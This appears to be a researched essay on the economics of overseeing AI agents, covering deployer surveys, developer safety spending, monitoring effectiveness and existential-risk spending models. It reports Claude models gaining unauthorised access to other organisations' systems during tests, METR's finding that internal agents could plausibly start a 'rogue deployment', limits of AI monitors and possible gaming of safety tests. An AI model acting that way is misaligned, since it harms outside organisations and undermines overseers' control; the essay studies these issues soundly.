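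## What firms spend on overseeing agents today

Economic theory gives several reasons to expect firms to spend too little on overseeing agents, but few firms reveal what they spend. Surveys of deployers cover priorities and tools more often than spending, and developers publish only a few figures. The evidence shows that firms don't ignore oversight, but not whether most of them spend the right amount.

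### What deployers report

Three surveys published between August and November 2026 asked companies how they control AI. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports one by the technology news site VentureBeat. *Businesses boost AI spending as governance lags behind* (Bacudo, 2026) reports one by a business conference. *Companies are spending more on AI governance and getting less control* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports one by DNSFilter, which sells software for filtering internet traffic.

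| Sponsor | Who answered | What the sponsor gains from alarming results |
|---|---|---|
| VentureBeat | Engineers, managers and directors at 107 companies | Readers |
| Business Transformation World Summit | 185 leaders of change programmes | Interest in its conference |
| DNSFilter | IT professionals (Pogorelec gives no number) | Customers for its software |

VentureBeat asked companies which tools for running agents they invest in most. Monitoring and debugging came first with 31%, followed by security and permissions with 30%. Only 19% named tools for organising the agents' work, which had come first in the same survey a month earlier. These companies are clearly paying for oversight, though some of the money makes agents work better rather than more safely, since even harmless agents need debugging.

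The same survey asked how companies control agents' spending on tokens, the units of text for which developers charge. About 30% used limits built into their agent platform, 25% had built software to intercept runaway agents, and 25% sent heavy work to cheaper models. The other 21% could only read logs afterwards. Because the sample was 107 companies, the true share of this last group could be anywhere from about 14% to 30%. The question covered only spending, so this group may include companies that restrict what their agents can access and could stop one from deleting files.

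Many of these companies have little to oversee so far. About a third said that no more than a quarter of their systems were true multi-step agents and most were basic assistants. They may have more to oversee in the future. Srikumar and Nguyen report that between November 2024 and February 2026, tools for taking actions, such as editing files or making payments, rose from 27% to 65% of the tools agents use.

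In the conference's survey, 46% of organisations had a policy on governing AI, and 27% had none and no plans for one. Nearly 60% planned to invest in agents over the next year, so roughly one in seven, at least, planned to do so without yet having a policy. These figures don't measure spending on oversight. A wholesaler that paid a clerk $40,000 to approve its agent's emails but never wrote a policy would count as having none, while a firm that wrote a policy and spent nothing on oversight would count among the 46%.

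Among DNSFilter's respondents, 74.5% said their security budgets were larger than a year earlier, and 40.3% said they would put their next dollar into AI security and governance, compared with 25.5% for cloud security. Yet 61.8% could not say that every security tool they owned was actively monitored. Monitoring may be better than that figure suggests, because a firm with one unmonitored tool gives the same answer as a firm that monitors none. If each firm had 30 tools and each tool had a 97% chance of being monitored, 60% of firms would still have at least one unmonitored tool.

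DNSFilter's records of internet traffic, which cover more than 43,000 North American organisations, are more informative than its questionnaire. Over two working days in August 2026, 15.2% of these organisations connected to more than ten AI vendors, but only 0.5% of survey respondents thought their employees used more than ten AI tools. The survey covered a different group, and a single employee can add a vendor to an organisation's count. But the gap suggests that many managers don't know how much AI they have to oversee, and a firm can't estimate its expected loss from tools it hasn't noticed.

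### Spending that buys little control

A firm can also spend a lot on oversight without reducing its risk much. In DNSFilter's survey, 61.5% of respondents could not say that all their security tools were properly configured. A badly configured monitor costs as much as a good one but removes less risk, so two firms with the same budget may face very different risks, as in the worked example.

What firms spend on oversight also depends on when they add it. Slater-Robins (2026) interviewed analysts at two technology advisory firms, Forrester and ISG, for *The hidden cost of AI is now governance*. David Menninger of ISG said that in many companies the biggest governance cost had been adding controls to AI systems already in use. Adding controls late can mean months of extra work, and manual approval can become a bottleneck. A large oversight budget may therefore reflect poor planning. Slater-Robins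 adds that governance probably costs companies less than tokens and licences do, but gives no amounts.

A monitor is also of little use if nobody has time to act on its alerts. Srikumar and Nguyen cite computer security teams, who face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss important ones.

Organisations in DNSFilter's records blocked only 0.75% of requests to AI services, but this low rate probably doesn't mean that money spent on filtering was wasted. Pogorelec notes that allowing the rest may be deliberate. If one request in 10,000 were dangerous, a filter that blocked 0.75% would already be stopping at least 74 harmless requests for every dangerous one.

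These surveys did not measure losses, so they do not prove that any firm spends too much on oversight in total. To prove that, a researcher would have to find firms whose last dollar of oversight prevented less than a dollar of loss.

### What developers disclose

The clearest figure for a developer is that safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's research computing in one week of 2026, according to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026). Gan also estimates from the company's accounts that serving paying customers took at most 27% to 38% of its spending on computing. If research took all the rest, safety would have received about 4% of the total.

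That 4% is a poor measure of spending on oversight. It covers a single week and leaves out salaries, which may be a large part of the cost of safety work. It also includes research that may not improve the supervision of any agent now in use and excludes the monitors that run alongside Anthropic's products.

In 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to making superintelligent AI safe. The pledge didn't cover computing power acquired later, and if a company's total doubles every year, 20% of what it has today is 2.5% of what it will have in three years. Google DeepMind published a plan in June 2026 for monitoring the agents that write its code. Srikumar and Nguyen quote its warning that "it will take increasingly costly measures to contain and oversee them", but this is a forecast of rising costs and doesn't include a budget figure.

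Written commitments are more common than spending figures. Twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most advanced models in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, but most such measures remain voluntary.

Anthropic might spend more on oversight than a purely profit-seeking firm because it is a public benefit corporation. According to its filing to sell shares to the public, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company's conduct affects and a stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. In the terms of the Gordon–Loeb model, such a company could count some external loss as its own.

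But the law does not say how much weight those other interests must get. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the October version that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to bear real costs for safety, and would slow development only if the whole industry did. A month later, Anthropic delayed training its next model without waiting for its rivals. So a company's statements to investors may be a poor guide to what it will pay for. The same is true of risk warnings, which fill 94 pages of the filing according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

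### Whether the monitoring works

An outside review of Anthropic's oversight is more useful than its budget would be. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing unintended goals is low. It describes software that reviews agents' work afterwards and measures that block harmful actions, such as confining agents to isolated computers. The argument relies more on the models themselves than on this oversight. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that a model has severe hidden faults that affect everything it does. If one did, Anthropic rates its safeguards as only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

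METR published its assessment in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed. Based on examples Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

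Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

Customers who see only the public evidence may therefore overrate a developer's care, which makes it harder for them to reward careful developers. And if the risk is low because today's models have limited abilities, a developer that spends the same on oversight next year could be much less safe with a more capable model.

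Two lapses at Anthropic show that a firm can have a control that doesn't work. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, describes Anthropic's disclosure of an eleven-month gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse, which it had not noticed earlier. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists another disclosure, that agents had access to sensitive resources without restrictions or monitoring. Anthropic would still have answered yes to a survey asking whether it used filters and monitors.

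Anthropic's search for past incidents gives an idea of how much work monitoring takes. In July 2026 it announced that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems in three cases during security tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 records of the models' work. That scan missed some records, and in August Anthropic found a fourth case, dating from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes what it did next:

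1. Software scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access.
2. It flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%.
3. Claude reviewed the flagged records and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious.

A person spending one minute on each record would need about 4,000 working years to read all 481 million, and 77 to read the flagged ones. Human review on this scale is not feasible at any budget. Because Claude was judging the work of other Claude models, it may have shared their blind spots.

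Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the first three incidents partly to a failure of operational security, meaning ordinary precautions, and partly to the models' behaviour. Other developers have similar problems. Srikumar and Nguyen report that an agent inside Meta exposed sensitive data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it. METR examined agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, and its *Progress Report* (2026) says the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people knowing.

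### What it would take to call a budget too low

To compare a budget with the 37% limit, a firm needs an expected loss. DNSFilter's survey offers a rough frequency, since 20.1% of respondents said that an unapproved AI tool had caused a security incident. If all these incidents happened within a year, the limit would be about $12,600 at the median cost of a breach in Romanosky's study, or $436,000 at the average cost. A firm that spent $100,000 on oversight would be at eight times the first limit but under a quarter of the second. A researcher could use these figures to support almost any verdict. A better one would require several kinds of data from the same firms:

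- what their agents can reach and how many actions they take;
- how many serious failures they have, including any found much later;
- what each failure costs the firm and, separately, everyone else;
- how much they spend on each kind of oversight;
- how many failures they would have had with less oversight.

The last item is the hardest to get, because it requires comparing firms. Suppose firms with small budgets have a 4% yearly chance of a serious failure and firms with large budgets have a 2% chance. Researchers would have to follow about 1,140 firms of each kind for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, but VentureBeat's whole sample was 107.

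A sample that large could still show more incidents at firms with more oversight, even if oversight prevents incidents. Firms with dangerous agents have reason to spend more on oversight and may still fail more often. Firms that look harder also find more failures, as Anthropic did when it discovered its fourth incident.

Even the measurements of the most serious risks are in dispute. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there is no settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems would try to escape human control. Companies publish test results, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests.

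Gan works around the missing data by assuming a level of risk. In a hypothetical 18-month period of rapid progress, a developer starts with 5% of its computing power devoted to safety research. If customers gave up 11.5% of the value they would otherwise get from the service, the developer could raise that share to 14.8%. Using the same sacrifice to do more of the safety work early would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk were lower. The result shows that tripling a small share could be valuable if the danger is anywhere near that large, but not that 5% is too low in reality, because Gan took the starting risks from a forecasting group's example and chose the 11.5% as an illustration.

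### What society should spend on the worst risks

The economist Charles Jones has estimated what society should spend to reduce existential risk from AI, which in his model is the chance that it kills everyone. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, writes that chance as

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀·exp(−αx)

Here x is yearly spending as a share of GDP, δ₀ is the chance of extinction with no spending, φ is the share of the risk that spending can remove, and α measures how effectively spending removes it. The first term is the risk that spending cannot remove, and the second has the same shape as the exponential failure function. As with a firm, the best amount to spend is the one at which the last dollar buys a dollar's worth of safety.

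| Assumption | Baseline | Range in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction without spending | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of it that money can remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Part of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5–20 |

Under the baseline assumptions, Jones estimates that the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade. This falls to 8.3% if the risk is half as large, and to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. These figures consider only people alive today. Including one future generation of the same size raises the baseline figure to 29.5%. Across ten million simulations with varying assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mostly those where the risk was small or spending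 did little to reduce it.

However, the baseline spending costs more than its benefit is worth. With GDP of $85,000 per person, spending 15.8% of it a year for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. This cuts the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. Jones appears to count ten years of spending when calculating the fall in risk, but only one year of lost consumption when calculating the cost.

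If all ten years count as a cost, the first dollar spent in the baseline buys only about 41 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile once the starting risk exceeds about 2.5%. Jones cites a survey in which AI researchers' median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. If the risk over the next decade were 5%, the best amount would be roughly 8% to 10% of GDP a year. Very large spending can therefore still be justified, but only if the risk is higher than Jones's baseline assumes.

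*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, finds that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid existential risk, even on the lowest estimates of the danger. It concludes that underinvestment is "colossal". But the 10% figure is what people would pay to eliminate the risk, and real oversight removes only part of it. For the same reason, the firm in the worked example would pay up to $600,000 a year to eliminate its risk, but its best oversight budget was $205,600.

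Actual spending is far below any of these amounts. Jones told Gilson (2026) that the United States should spend at least 1% of its GDP on safety, or more than $310 billion a year, which he called "way bigger than anything we're spending now". He is very probably right that spending is lower than that. Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year at its third-quarter pace, and if ten companies of that size each spent 6% of their revenue on safety, the total would be about $41 billion, or 13% of Jones's minimum. Whether spending should be as high as he proposes depends on how large the risk is and how much of it the money would remove.

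### How the predictions compare with the evidence

| Prediction | What the figures show | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers check less carefully as agents improve | The surveys did not measure how carefully people check | Untested |
| Firms spend too little because others bear the harm | The surveys did not separate firms' losses from other people's | Untested |
| Firms with few assets take less care | Smaller companies were slightly more likely to control agents' bills only through logs | Too few companies to tell |
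| A partner's failure can spread | All four Anthropic incidents occurred in tests built by the same outside partner | Supported, but says nothing about spending |
| No developer will wait while rivals continue | OpenAI and Anthropic both held back models in 2026 | Contradicted |
| Firms neglect a danger until something happens | Anthropic searched far more widely after finding a fourth incident | Consistent, but has another explanation |

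The third row relies on a small difference in VentureBeat's survey, where 23% of companies with fewer than 10,000 employees had only logs, compared with 18% of larger ones. If the survey covered equal numbers of each, the true share could be as much as 20 percentage points higher among the smaller companies or 10 points higher among the larger ones. Number of employees is also a crude measure of whether a company could pay for the harm it causes. Among developers, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October by Mowshowitz's count, more than six times the $20 billion liability in Trout's test, so it could now pay such a claim without new investors.

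The last row has two possible explanations. Cotra reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their training to improve safety after a run of incidents in 2026. Managers may have ignored the danger until the incidents made it vivid, or they may have estimated it sensibly and then learned that it was greater. If the danger stays the same but spending later falls back as memories fade, as firms' cash holdings did after hurricanes, neglect is the better explanation.

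Token bills are the closest thing to a test of whether firms neglect their own interests, because the company that runs an agent pays the whole bill. Harm to outsiders therefore cannot explain why a fifth of VentureBeat's companies had no way to stop a runaway agent from spending. Either runaway bills are too small to justify the cost of a cap, or these companies have misjudged the danger. Comparing each company's largest unexpected bill with the price of a cap would help show which.
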